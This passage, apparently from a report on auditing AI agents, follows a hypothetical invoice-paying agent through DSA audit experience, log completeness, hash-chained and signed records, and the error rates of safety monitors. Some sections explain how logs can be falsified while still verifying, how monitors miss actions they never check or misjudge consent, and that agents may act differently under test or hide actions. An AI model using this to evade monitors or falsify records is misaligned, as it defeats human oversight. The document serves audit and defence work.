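A company that writes its own test may write an easy one. The IAASB therefore does not accept specially written criteria if they lead to a misleading report. It also considers it desirable that the report's users, or whoever commissioned the work, acknowledge that the criteria suit their purposes. For the invoice agent, the company could show the draft criterion to its bank and a few large suppliers, who would have good reason to object if the criterion allowed ten changed account numbers.

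### Experience from the Digital Services Act

European auditors have already had to judge whether companies met broad legal duties of this kind. Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large online platforms and search engines to have an independent audit every year, and 19 services published their first reports at the end of 2024. The European Commission expected these reports to offer "a comparative basis for public scrutiny". The Commission's audit rules require relevant, sufficient and reliable evidence, but neither the rules nor the Act sets thresholds for that evidence.

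#### The benchmarks

Most auditors in the first audits under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) came from the largest accounting firms, including EY, which audited Facebook. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that EY copied the Act's wording into its report as the audit criteria and added Facebook's own definitions where they existed. EY's agreement with Meta, Facebook's owner, excluded opinions on legal interpretation. The audit therefore used 72 hours as the benchmark for handling users' complaints in a "timely" way and "without undue delay", and counted a user as "frequently" posting illegal content after seven infringements in a year.

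An auditor can test these numbers, but Holznagel objects that the auditor is then checking compliance with the company's reading of the law rather than the law itself. Under the Commission's rules, auditors should draw on benchmarks the company supplies. Holznagel thinks this applies to the choice of metrics but not to the meaning of the duty. He seems to be right, since otherwise a platform that defined "timely" as one year could pass the audit.

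*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík et al., 2026) compares the public versions of four audit reports, on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. One duty it examines bans platforms from showing advertising based on profiling to users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be under 18. For Facebook and Instagram, reasonable certainty meant the user's stated age. A 12-year-old who claimed to be 20 was therefore not counted as a minor, and a platform could pass no matter how many such children used it. For YouTube, EY reported that it had validated the sorting of minors and adults "with reasonable accuracy", but gave no method or accuracy figure.

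The auditors also accepted quite different evidence of compliance with the ban on targeting advertisements with sensitive data such as health or sexual orientation. For YouTube, they accepted a list of permitted targeting options that contained no sensitive categories. For Meta, they accepted a contract that made someone else responsible for the data in a campaign, and for TikTok, a filter that blocked forbidden keywords. Solarova and colleagues note that neither YouTube's list nor TikTok's filter shows whether advertisers can reach the same people by combining permitted data. Readers also can't use such reports to compare the platforms, which was part of the reports' purpose.

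One auditor, FTI Consulting, did more to set its own benchmarks when it audited X. It had to judge whether the platform's terms were in clear and plain language, so it ran readability tests and disclosed the benchmark it used.

#### What auditors declined to conclude

EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG gave none on six for TikTok. Both firms explained that the Commission was investigating these matters and might hold evidence against the platform that the auditors had not seen. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, traces this practice to guidance from an industry group and suspects that the firms feared liability if the Commission later disagreed with them. Holznagel finds no basis for the practice in the Act and notes that, according to EY, Facebook had cooperated fully. FTI did give conclusions on X, some of them negative,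 despite an open investigation. X then hired a different auditor, which declined to give conclusions on the same matters.

EY, KPMG and Deloitte also explicitly disclaimed assurance on the platforms' algorithmic systems. EY's disclaimer for YouTube covered the systems' design, operation and monitoring. A similar disclaimer in an audit of the invoice agent would exclude the agent itself, although the auditor could still report on the supplier register.

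The broadest duties, in Articles 34 and 35, are to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, for example to public debate or fundamental rights. Albert reviewed all 19 first reports and found that the auditors mostly checked whether the platforms had a documented process that linked risks to measures. Only X received a negative opinion on these articles.

KPMG (2026) reports that positive opinions across the DSA audits rose from 72 to 79 per cent in the second year, while negative ones fell from 11 to 6 per cent. KPMG, which conducts some of these audits, calls this a steady improvement. But we can't tell from the percentages whether the platforms behaved better or the auditors applied easier criteria. The four reports that Solarova and colleagues read give reason for caution, because TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor admitted that it could not assess something, while other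 platforms received positive ones for claims with little published support.

The third round suggests that a regulator can help by supplying some of the detail. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting children online. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that most companies now compare their processes with these guidelines, so auditors have a benchmark that the companies did not write. FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, rejecting the site's reasons for not introducing age verification throughout.

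### Precise criteria and box-ticking

Critics of the DSA audits also see problems with definite criteria. Albert warns that reducing new social and technical problems to a checklist of documents and internal controls favours procedure over substance. For example, the DSA requires platforms to keep the documents behind their risk assessments. This requirement is among the easiest to audit, and nearly every platform passed, but keeping the documents doesn't make a platform safer.

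The invoice company could have the same problem. Suppose the agent receives a forged letter about a supplier's new account and emails an employee in the accounts department, who enters the new account number. The agent didn't use its credentials to send a forbidden request, so the company meets the criterion, but the money still goes to the thief.

An outcome test can catch this. The auditor takes every account number that changed during the six months, whoever entered it, and confirms it with the supplier using contact details from an older contract. This works even if nobody foresaw the forged letter. Holznagel gives a real case where such a test would have helped. Platforms must offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling, and campaign groups had pointed out that Facebook and Instagram did not keep the user's choice of that feed. EY did not report this as a problem, but a tester who selected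 the option and logged in again later could have noticed it. Solarova and colleagues propose making such tests routine by simulating users and observing how the platform responds.

Outcome tests need precise criteria too. Solarova and colleagues acknowledge that the settings of a test account or the length of a session can change the result, and that researchers have not agreed on a threshold for when a platform is profiling someone. The bank-details test is easier because the supplier knows its own account number. Without an independent fact like that, two auditors may disagree about the outcome as much as about the law.

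The objection that precise criteria encourage box-ticking is strongest when the audit consists only of checking the criterion. But vague wording doesn't solve this, because auditors fell back on checking paperwork when they assessed the DSA's broadest duties. It seems better to combine a precise criterion with an outcome test whose details the company doesn't know in advance. The IAASB's standard allows this. The report's users must have access to the criteria, but the standard warns auditors that discussing the nature and timing of detailed procedures with the company can make those procedures too predictable. The company can therefore know that its register must refuse every change to an account number, without knowing which changes the auditor will attempt or when.

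## Records of what an agent did

Nobody watches the invoice agent make its 100,000 tool calls a month, and an auditor usually arrives after the month is over. To check whether the approval gate worked in September, the auditor has to rely on a log, a record that software writes automatically as events happen. Tests of the other controls depend on logs too. To calculate a monitor's detection rate, the share of improper actions it flags, the auditor has to know how many improper actions there were. The auditor also needs the times of the stop order and the agent's last action to measure how fast an employee can stop the agent, and the old account number to check that the company restored a changed one. If the log is incomplete or false, any of these results may be wrong without anyone noticing.

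### Five conditions for a usable record

Nian and colleagues start by defining the verdict an audit should produce as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), where s is the action, c is its context, ν is whether the action complied with a stated rule, r is whoever or whatever was responsible, and σ is the protection on the record. Each part depends on a different condition, and they argue that a verdict is incomplete or untrustworthy if any condition fails.

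| Condition | The auditor's question | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Action coverage rate: the share of relevant actions that appear in the log. Record fidelity: the average share of necessary fields that the log keeps for those actions. |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Lifecycle phase coverage: the share of the run's phases that the log shows. Gap burden: the total length of the missing phases. |
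| Policy checkability | Did the action follow the rules? | Structural policy decidability rate: the share of rules that the log can settle. |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible? | Attribution completeness: the share of relevant actions with a full chain of responsibility. |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Integrity strength: four levels, from no protection to signed records. |

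Suppose the agent sent 800 payments in September and the log has entries for 784 of them. The action coverage rate for payments is 784/800, or 98 per cent. To reconstruct a payment, the auditor needs the payee, the account number, the amount and the invoice number. If the entries contain only the amount, record fidelity is 25 per cent, and the auditor can't find out where the money went. The auditor also can't calculate the coverage rate from the log alone, because the log doesn't show that there were 800 payments.

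Lifecycle coverage matters when an agent tries something more than once. If the approval gate refuses a payment and the agent then splits it in two, a log that omits the refused attempt shows only two ordinary payments. Nian and colleagues report that current logs rarely show retries, approvals and handovers between agents as separate phases. They use two measures because a log that covers 90 per cent of the phases could be missing one step or a thousand. Neither measure distinguishes a phase that never happened from one that happened but wasn't logged. Marking the start and end of each phase might make it possible to tell them apart.

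The chain of responsibility should lead from the component that acted back to the person or organisation that started the task. If the invoice agent delegates currency conversion to another agent and that agent uses the wrong rate, a log of only the payment would make the error look like the invoice agent's.

The paper sets no minimum scores for these measures, so the auditor and the company have to choose them. Coverage of 98 per cent may be enough to study how the agent spends its time, but the 16 missing payments could include every fraudulent one.

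### One missing field

The paper's third condition concerns structural rules, which a machine can check, such as "an employee must approve any payment above 5,000 euros beforehand". A check of the record can find that the agent complied, that it violated the rule, or that the record is insufficient to decide.

The paper's main proposition concerns the third outcome, undecidable (⊥). Let π be a rule, L the log, and F the set of fields needed to decide π. The auditor pools everything in L about the steps that bear on the rule, including any approval steps. If any field in F is missing from the pool, then π(L) = ⊥. The proof is short because the paper defines a rule as decidable only if the pool contains every field in F. Nian and colleagues admit that the result isn't deep, but it means that logging more events doesn't help if none of the entries has the missing field.

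The invoice agent's log for part of one morning might look like this:

| Time | Action | Invoice | Amount (euros) | Account ending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Read invoice | 2231 | 7,000 | 4417 | Done |
| 10:02:38 | Match to order | 2231 | 7,000 | | Done |
| 10:03:05 | Send payment | 2231 | 7,000 | 4417 | Done |
| 10:04:20 | Send payment | 2232 | 300 | 9052 | Done |

The log has no field for the approver, so it doesn't show whether an employee approved invoice 2231 at 10:02:50 or nobody approved it. The auditor can't pass or fail the 7,000-euro payment, and a million more rows with the same columns would not change that. An auditor who checks each payment separately can still pass the 300-euro payment, because it complies with the rule whether or not anyone approved it. The proposition is stricter because it treats the rule as a whole.

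The auditor may find the answer in another record. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) works through similar cases with an invented agent that emails documents. By the same reasoning, if the approval system has its own complete log and that log shows no approval for the invoice, the payment broke the rule. If the approval system lost that morning's entries when the company moved its storage, the auditor can't infer a violation from the gap. The lost entries are a separate finding about record-keeping.

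This is fair to the company, but a company that never records approvals would never fail the rule. The auditor and the company can prevent this by agreeing on a second criterion, that every payment above 5,000 euros must have a recorded approver and approval time. The log above fails that criterion regardless of what happened that morning.

The fields therefore need to be chosen carefully before the audit period begins. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites compliance guidance that calls for a record of the agent's identity, the human authoriser, the data accessed, the operation, the outcome of the policy check and a timestamp. The guidance also calls for software to create the record at the time of the event, not reconstruct it after the task. A September 2026 internet standards draft on agent identity is less demanding. Zhao notes that its seven minimum fields include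 the action requested but not details such as the recipient. An invoice agent's log could meet that minimum without showing which account received the money.

The agent shouldn't fill in the approver field itself, since its own report of an approval doesn't prove that anyone gave it. Zhao would require a separate authorisation server to issue the approval and tie it to the details of the action. An approval to pay 7,000 euros to the account ending 4417 would then not cover a payment to any other account.

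### How far current agents meet the conditions

Nian and colleagues looked for evidence of these gaps in six well-known open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. Their scanning tool reported 617 security findings and rated 269 of them critical. About 64 per cent concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it. They reason that a project with such basic weaknesses is unlikely to produce trustworthy records.

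The findings are only a proxy, because the scan did not measure whether an auditor could reconstruct an action or decide whether a rule was followed. The researchers also built the scanning tool. When they ran a later version on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, automated sorting classed 615 of 680 raw findings as likely false positives, mostly because of privileges that OpenClaw intentionally grants to extensions. The tool's raw counts can therefore overstate the problem.

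*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent, and found none. Three frameworks kept a log to which the framework itself could only add entries, and the other thirteen kept neither kind of record. A language model made these judgements, and a model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16. People checked the first model's judgements only on other properties, and their agreement with it fell just short of the study's own target.

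Processing time does not seem to be the main obstacle. Nian and colleagues tested a firewall meant to block harmful tool calls that also wrote protected records, and the whole process added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call.

### What a signature can show

Nian and colleagues rank the protection of a log on four levels.

| Level | Protection | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Someone can change entries without detection. |
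| 1 | Append-only | Nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography protects each entry. |
| 2 | Hash-chained | Each entry is linked to the one before, so changing one breaks the later links. |
| 3 | Signed | A digital signature on entries or batches lets a third party verify them without relying on the original system. |

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and it changes if the data changes. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the previous entry. If an employee later alters the amount in the third entry, that entry's hash no longer matches the one stored in the fourth.

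A hash chain gives less protection against someone who controls the whole log, because they can rewrite it from any point and compute new hashes. Deleting entries from the end is even easier. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI-assisted genome design, explains that the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. If someone deleted every entry after 3 p.m. on 30 September, the remaining log would still pass verification. To detect this, the auditor needs the latest hash and the number of entries from a source outside the company's control.

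Signatures and chains also can't show that the software logged every event. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for protected agent logs, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. It protects the events that reach the recorder but doesn't guarantee that every event will reach it.

Dai and colleagues demonstrated the problem using aider, a coding agent. They added a hash chain to its harness, the software around the model, and then made the harness write false records. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. The chain verified in all 28 runs because it protects false entries just as well as true ones.

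The same thing can happen without any intent to deceive. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends three together, the harness rejects them, requests a single call, and saves neither the model's rejected reply nor the rejection message. For this or a similar reason, tool calls were missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs with one model, yet each record looked complete.

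Careful reading is an unreliable way to detect altered records, so it is a poor substitute for better records. Dai and colleagues made one alteration to each of 115 records and asked people and models whether someone had changed them. By majority vote, the human readers flagged 37 per cent of the altered records and 10 per cent of the originals. One model flagged 85 per cent of the altered records, but also 42 per cent of the originals.

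### Checking the log against outside records

An auditor can test whether the log is complete by comparing it with a record that the agent and its operators don't write. For payments, the obvious choice is the bank statement. The auditor has to look for each payment on the statement in the log, to find any that the log omits, and for each payment in the log on the statement, to find any that failed or never existed.

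In the September example, the bank statement gives the true total of 800, and the auditor investigates the 16 payments missing from the log. The agent may have paid by a route that nobody logged, the log may have dropped the entries, or an employee may have used the agent's login. The statement alone won't show which of these happened, but the bank may also know which program sent each order. Some differences between the log and the statement are harmless. A payment ordered on 30 September may reach the statement on 1 October, and the bank may combine several payments in one line. Matching individual payments is safer than matching monthly totals, because an omitted payment and an invented payment of the same amount would cancel out in the totals.

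Zhao proves that some evidence of this kind is necessary by comparing two possible histories. In the first, the agent makes two payments, both with approval. In the second, it also makes a third payment without approval and leaves it out of the log. The logs are identical, so any method that reads only the log must give the same verdict for both histories. That verdict can't be "every payment had approval", which is false in the second history, or "some payment lacked approval", which is false in the first. The only sound verdict is "undecidable". Signing the log doesn't change this, because the signed entries are also identical.

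A single payment above the limit can still disprove the claim if a complete approval log contains no approval for it. The proof assumes that the outside record is accurate, and that the company may omit actions from its own log but does not invent them. Zhao's email cases are teaching examples, and the paper does not test the method on a working agent.

Dai and colleagues tested a version of this by keeping a second log outside the harness. It recorded the messages to and from the model, the processes that started and the files that changed. They then checked the second log and the harness's record against each other. In the test closest to an audit, they set the comparison rules before any records existed. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

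The second log also helped when the harness gave false results to both the model and the auditor. In these runs, the harness changed a failed software test into a pass before the model saw the result, so the log of messages contained the false result too. The log of processes still held the test's real exit code and exposed all 11 false results. These were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, and the method assumes that whoever keeps the second log is honest. The researchers checked this assumption against the model provider's own copies of 708 calls, all of which matched.

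*Bounded Agents* (2026) describes another approach, in which an action can't go ahead until separate software has stored a record of it. The paper concludes that the resulting log is complete, but this is true only for actions that pass through that software. An invoice agent that still had a working password for the bank's website could make a payment there without leaving an entry in the log.

The evidence available to an auditor depends on the action. The bank has a record of each payment, the supplier register has a history of changed account numbers, and a mail server has a copy of each email. But the agent may read a confidential contract without leaving any trace outside its own log. Payments that the gate refuses never reach the bank, so the auditor can count them only if the gate keeps its own log. Some records are also more independent than others. Engineers who run both the agent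 and the approval system could alter the records of both, but they can't alter a statement that the auditor gets directly from the bank.

### When the log is missing

Sometimes only the agent's output survives, for example because someone copied a report into an email. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for identifying which of several agents wrote each part of such a text. Each agent has a secret key that slightly shifts its choice of words. An auditor who holds the keys moves a window along the text, scores how well each key fits, and looks for the points where the best-fitting key changes.

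In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 82 to 87 per cent of tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent. In a harder test, which used transcripts of failed tasks without the agents' names, it helped to identify the agent responsible for the failure in about 22 to 24 per cent of cases, compared with at most about 4 per cent for other methods. An auditor who relied on it would still usually blame the wrong agent or none.

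The method also requires the company to build in the keys beforehand, and assumes that the agents use them honestly. It would do little for the invoice agent, because a payment order consists mostly of an amount and an account number, which leave no choice of words. It also can't recover the identity of an approver that no system recorded. Signing a log later has a similar limit, because the signature can't show that nobody changed the log before it was signed.

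### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The systems must be able to record events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring during use. The article specifies log fields only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and, in something close to an approver field, the people who verified the result.

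Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control. They must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. These rules apply from the same dates as the oversight duties.

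Six months is short for an audit. If a company keeps each entry for only that long, an auditor who starts in August on the period from January to June would have no log for January and only part of the log for February. The limit to logs under the organisation's control also matters, because a company that rents its agent from a supplier may hold very little of the log.

The duties don't apply to the invoice agent, because it isn't a high-risk system. Article 12 alone doesn't let an auditor decide whether a particular log is good enough, because it doesn't specify which records would settle a claim or who should write them. Standards are meant to add detail, and Zhao reports that by September 2026 an international standard on AI logging had reached its final draft and the European draft on logging and oversight was awaiting approval.

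### Privacy and trade secrets

A log detailed enough to answer every question an auditor might ask also contains information that the company has reason to protect. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a complete log may hold the full task, the agent's intermediate reasoning and personal data the agent retrieved, which makes it attractive to attackers. The invoice agent's log would include the names and bank details of self-employed suppliers. It could also reveal the prices the company negotiated and its software supplier's instructions for the agent, which either business may regard as trade secrets.

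European data protection law requires organisations to limit personal data to what they need for a purpose. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed audit logs can conflict with this and don't claim to have solved it. The conflict is sharpest over the completeness of the logs, because a second log of everything that passes between the agent and the model also copies most of the sensitive material.

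For structural rules, though, the auditor often needs much less. Zhao suggests that the outside record keep only the fields the decision rule requires, with limits on access and retention. To check the approval rule, the auditor needs the amount, the account, the approver and the two times, but not the text of the invoice. The log could store a hash of the invoice, and the company could produce the invoice itself for the payments the auditor selects. A plain hash would not hide an amount, because anyone could hash all the likely amounts and compare the results with the logged hash.

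Encryption is another compromise. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents of entries by default and lets the company disclose them one at a time. This protects prices and personal data, but the auditor, not the company, has to choose which entries to open.

Redaction can recreate the problem of the missing field. If the company deletes approvers' names to protect its employees, the auditor again can't tell from the records whether the approval rule was followed. The company could instead replace each name with a code and let the auditor check the codes against the list of employees authorized to approve payments.

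## Detecting improper behaviour

If the invoice agent changes a supplier's account number on 2 September and nobody reads the log until the audit, the log doesn't protect the supplier. The company also needs a monitor, which is software that checks the agent's actions as they happen or soon afterwards and raises an alert when one looks improper. In *How Contracts Can Address Agentic AI Monitoring Risk*, Parker and McKinney (2026) ask what a vendor's promise of "continuous monitoring" means if an agent can interfere with the systems that detect and report its behaviour. Even if the agent can't interfere, the promise doesn't specify how much the monitor may miss.

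### From a tool call to a human reviewer

Suppose the agent requests a payment of 4,800 euros. The monitor receives the request, along with the order and the supplier's record. It runs a fast check on the request, then a slower check only if the fast one flags a problem. If the slower check also finds a problem, the monitor sends an alert, and an employee decides whether the payment was improper. The company can miss an improper payment at any of these steps.

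Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a similar monitor in its "auto mode", which replaces most of the approvals users would otherwise give by hand. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it works. File searches and edits inside the user's project go ahead without a check. For most other calls, a classifier (a language model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous) gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags a call, it examines the same material again and reasons before deciding. If it still decides to block the call, the agent receives the reason and can try another way. The user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so no person reviews most of the blocks.

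The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to make a wrong decision. It removed the results because they may contain an attacker's instructions. The classifier therefore can't tell whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up. If a monitor for the invoice agent received the same inputs, it couldn't tell whether an account number came from the supplier register or from a forged letter, so it would need its own access to the register.

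OpenAI's monitor for its GPT-6 Astra model runs alongside the agent instead of checking each action beforehand. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the monitor can pause or end a conversation when it detects a potentially serious problem, but it may miss misbehaviour, and harm can occur before it intervenes. It is also more limited with some ways of connecting to the model. For certain requests, it can send an alert but can't link the requests into a sequence or pause the agent. An auditor therefore has to test the monitor through the connection that the audited company uses.

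### Four measures and the base rate

Suppose 20 of the invoice agent's 100,000 calls in September are improper. The monitor flags 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improper calls | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Proper calls | about 1,000 | about 98,980 | 99,980 |

Four measures describe how well the monitor works:

- The detection rate is the share of improper calls that the monitor flags, here 18/20, or 90 per cent. The miss rate is the remaining 10 per cent.
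- The false alarm rate is the share of proper calls that the monitor flags, here 1 per cent.
- Precision is the share of flagged calls that really are improper, here 18/1,018, or 1.8 per cent.
- Time to detection is the time from the improper action to the alert.

Fewer than 2 per cent of the alerts are real, even though a monitor with a 90 per cent detection rate and a 1 per cent false alarm rate sounds accurate. This is because there are about 5,000 proper calls for every improper one. If p is the share of calls that are improper (the base rate), d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then

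precision = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

On a test set where half the calls are improper, the same monitor would have a precision of 98.9 per cent. A vendor could truthfully advertise that figure, but the company could infer almost nothing from it about its own alerts. For half of the September alerts to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.018 per cent, or about one in 5,550 proper calls.

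Low precision also affects the human review. At five minutes per alert, reviewing 1,018 alerts would take an employee about 85 hours a month. An employee who correctly dismisses 98 of every 100 alerts may also start dismissing real ones. If the employee recognises 80 per cent of the real alerts, the monitor and the employee together detect only 72 per cent of improper calls. The criterion must therefore specify whether an improper call counts as detected when the monitor raises an alert or only when an employee recognises the problem.

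A criterion that fixes only some of the measures is easy to meet with a poor monitor. A monitor that flags every call has a perfect detection rate, and one that flags nothing has no false alarms. A monitor that flags only the most blatant fraud may have perfect precision and miss everything else. A check that runs once a month could score well on all three rates and still find a diverted payment too late for the company to get the money back. A usable criterion might read:

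The monitor must flag at least 95 per cent of improper requests to pay an invoice or change bank details, and may flag no more than 0.1 per cent of proper calls. At least one alert in ten must concern an improper call. An alert about an improper request must reach an employee within ten minutes of the request.

With 20 improper calls a month, a monitor that just met the two rates would raise about 119 alerts, 19 of them real. But in a month when the agent did nothing improper, every alert would be false, so the company would fail the precision requirement. OpenAI reports that only false positives and synthetic tests have triggered its monitor's severity level for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. The precision requirement should therefore apply only over periods with enough confirmed cases, or the criterion could limit the number of alerts per employee instead.

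### How many seeded tests support a claim

An auditor can't measure a detection rate if the agent does nothing improper during the test. *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (2026) tested a safeguard on Claude Code using tasks that included attacks, but the agent never proposed an unauthorised action in 288 runs. The paper therefore concludes that the safeguard's efficacy remained uncalibrated. In a seeded test, the auditor avoids this problem by planting known improper actions and counting how many the monitor flags.

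The number of tests needed follows from a short calculation. If the monitor's true detection rate is d and the tests are independent, the chance that it flags all n planted actions is dⁿ. Suppose the auditor wants to support the claim that the rate is at least D. A monitor below that rate should have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, which is what 95 per cent confidence means here. The auditor therefore needs

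Dⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln D.

For a detection rate of 95 per cent, this gives 2.996/0.0513 = 58.4, which rounds up to 59 tests.

| Claimed detection rate | Tests needed if the monitor misses nothing |
|---|---|
| At least 95 per cent | 59 |
| At least 99 per cent | 299 |
| At least 99.9 per cent | 2,995 |

The number of test cases an auditor needs is roughly three divided by the miss rate the claim allows, so each extra nine in the claimed detection rate, such as going from 99 to 99.9 per cent, makes the audit about ten times as large.

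Good monitors often fail a test that allows no misses. A monitor that detects 98 per cent of improper actions would miss at least one of 59 about 70 per cent of the time. The auditor can allow one miss and still support the 95 per cent claim, but then needs 93 tests, or 124 to allow two. The auditor has to choose the number of tests beforehand, because adding more after each miss until the result looks good gives a bad monitor a higher chance of passing than the calculation assumes.

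The tests also have to differ from one another. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an outside evaluation by Trajectory Labs, which hid malicious instructions in material that the agent would read. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. This would support an attack success rate below about 0.4 per cent if all 720 attempts were independent, but if the ten runs of a scenario tend to end the same way, the evidence is closer to that from 72 tests, which support only a rate below about 4 per cent. Similarly, testing the invoice agent with 59 copies of one fake invoice that differ only in the amount would provide little more evidence than a single test. The Trajectory Labs result is also weak evidence of how well the monitor works, because on average only 0.09 per cent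 of attacks succeeded when the models ran without it.

The planted actions must not cause harm. For example, the auditor could direct false payments to accounts set up for the test, provided the monitor can't tell from those accounts that it is being tested. To measure the false alarm rate, the auditor also needs a large sample of the agent's ordinary calls, since planted improper actions can't produce a false alarm.

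### Published error rates

Most published figures on agent monitors in real use come from the companies that make them. Zhu and Cai note that results in such company documents typically have not been independently replicated and lack complete denominators. The figures for Claude Code's auto mode are unusually detailed and include most of the sample sizes. A dash in the table means the test did not measure that error.

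| Test of the auto mode classifier | Sample | Missed | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic employees' ordinary calls | 10,000 | — | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | 17% | — |
| Synthetic attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | 5.7% | — |
| Dangerous commands planted in a study with paid testers | 1,053 | 11% | — |

The first three rows show the results for both stages of the classifier together. The fast stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5 per cent of ordinary calls and missed 6.6 per cent of the real overreaching actions. Adding the second stage removed most of the false alarms but let through more of the overreaching actions. If the invoice agent's monitor had the same rates, the fast stage alone would raise about 8,500 false alerts a month and miss one or two of the 20 improper calls. Both stages together would raise about 400 false alerts and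 miss three or four improper calls. Only about 4 per cent of their alerts would be real.

The 17 per cent figure is the most relevant to real misconduct but also the least certain. It is based on only 52 actions, so a standard 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic also collected these actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The sample leaves out anything nobody noticed, so the miss rate in practice may be higher.

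In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The invoice agent's monitor could make the same mistake if an employee wrote "please settle the open invoices" and the agent paid one the company was disputing. A separate approval record tied to the invoice and the amount would give the monitor less to interpret.

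In the study with paid testers, each of the 1,053 testers worked through a series of permission requests, one of which the researchers had replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6 per cent), whereas the classifier blocked the same commands in 937 (89 per cent). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. They were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. Even so, the decline is a reason to seed alerts throughout an employee's working day, not only at the start.

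OpenAI publishes the number of flags its monitor raised, which is neither a detection rate nor a false alarm rate. The company simulated how GPT-6 Astra would have continued 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks, and the monitor raised 34 flags at the two highest severity levels, compared with 73 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The lower count could mean that the newer model did fewer improper things or that the monitor missed more of them.

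### Why a result may not carry over

A seeded test supports claims only about the kinds of misconduct the auditor planted. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test of the auto mode classifier that varied factors such as how many objects a request could affect and how risky the setting was. The classifier missed 115 of 142 improper actions (81 per cent) and wrongly stopped 22 of 111 proper ones. In Anthropic's tests, the miss rate was 17 per cent. BestHub does not regard the two results as contradictory, and they do rest on very different sets of actions.

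The same results show that a monitor can miss improper actions because it never checks them. Among actions of the type that auto mode sends to the classifier, the miss rate was 70 per cent. The published figures imply that 51 of the 115 misses were actions that auto mode allows without sending them to the classifier. Similarly, if the invoice agent's monitor checked only payments, it would miss an email in which the agent asks an employee to enter a thief's account number, however well it checked payments.

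The auditor therefore has to list the kinds of misconduct before the test. For the invoice agent these might be duplicate payments, split payments, changed account numbers, invented suppliers and payments without an order. The auditor needs 295 tests to support a 95 per cent detection rate for each of the five. If the auditor spread 60 tests evenly over the five kinds and the monitor missed none, the 12 tests of each kind would support a detection rate of only about 78 per cent. The combined result would support an overall detection rate of 95 per cent only if all five kinds were equally common.

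The result also no longer holds when the company changes the model behind the agent, because the new model may make different mistakes or leave different traces. One of OpenAI's monitoring systems screens for misuse using patterns in a model's internal activity, and OpenAI trains and tunes its classifiers separately for each model because these patterns differ. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that received the full record of an agent's work generally did worse with GPT-6 Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol.

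Changing the monitor has the same effect, even if the change is an improvement. Apollo Research, a safety testing company, planted synthetic attacks in records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic examples that its classifier had missed. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. On attacks that Anthropic had no access to, the new version caught about half of those that the old one had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those that the old one had caught. An auditor who had tested only the old version would have been wrong about some attacks in both groups. Anthropic warns against reading the 7 per cent as the miss rate on real traffic, since Apollo designed the attacks to find failures.

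The audit report should name the versions of the model and the monitor, and the company should repeat the test whenever either changes. This may be difficult if the company rents its agent from a supplier who updates it without notice.

An agent may also behave differently during a test or hide what it does from a monitor, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges for GPT-6 Astra. In a seeded test, the auditor plants the improper actions, so the test does not depend on the agent misbehaving. But if the planted actions are more obvious than the ones an agent would try to hide, the test will overstate the monitor's detection rate.

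### Misconduct that nobody notices

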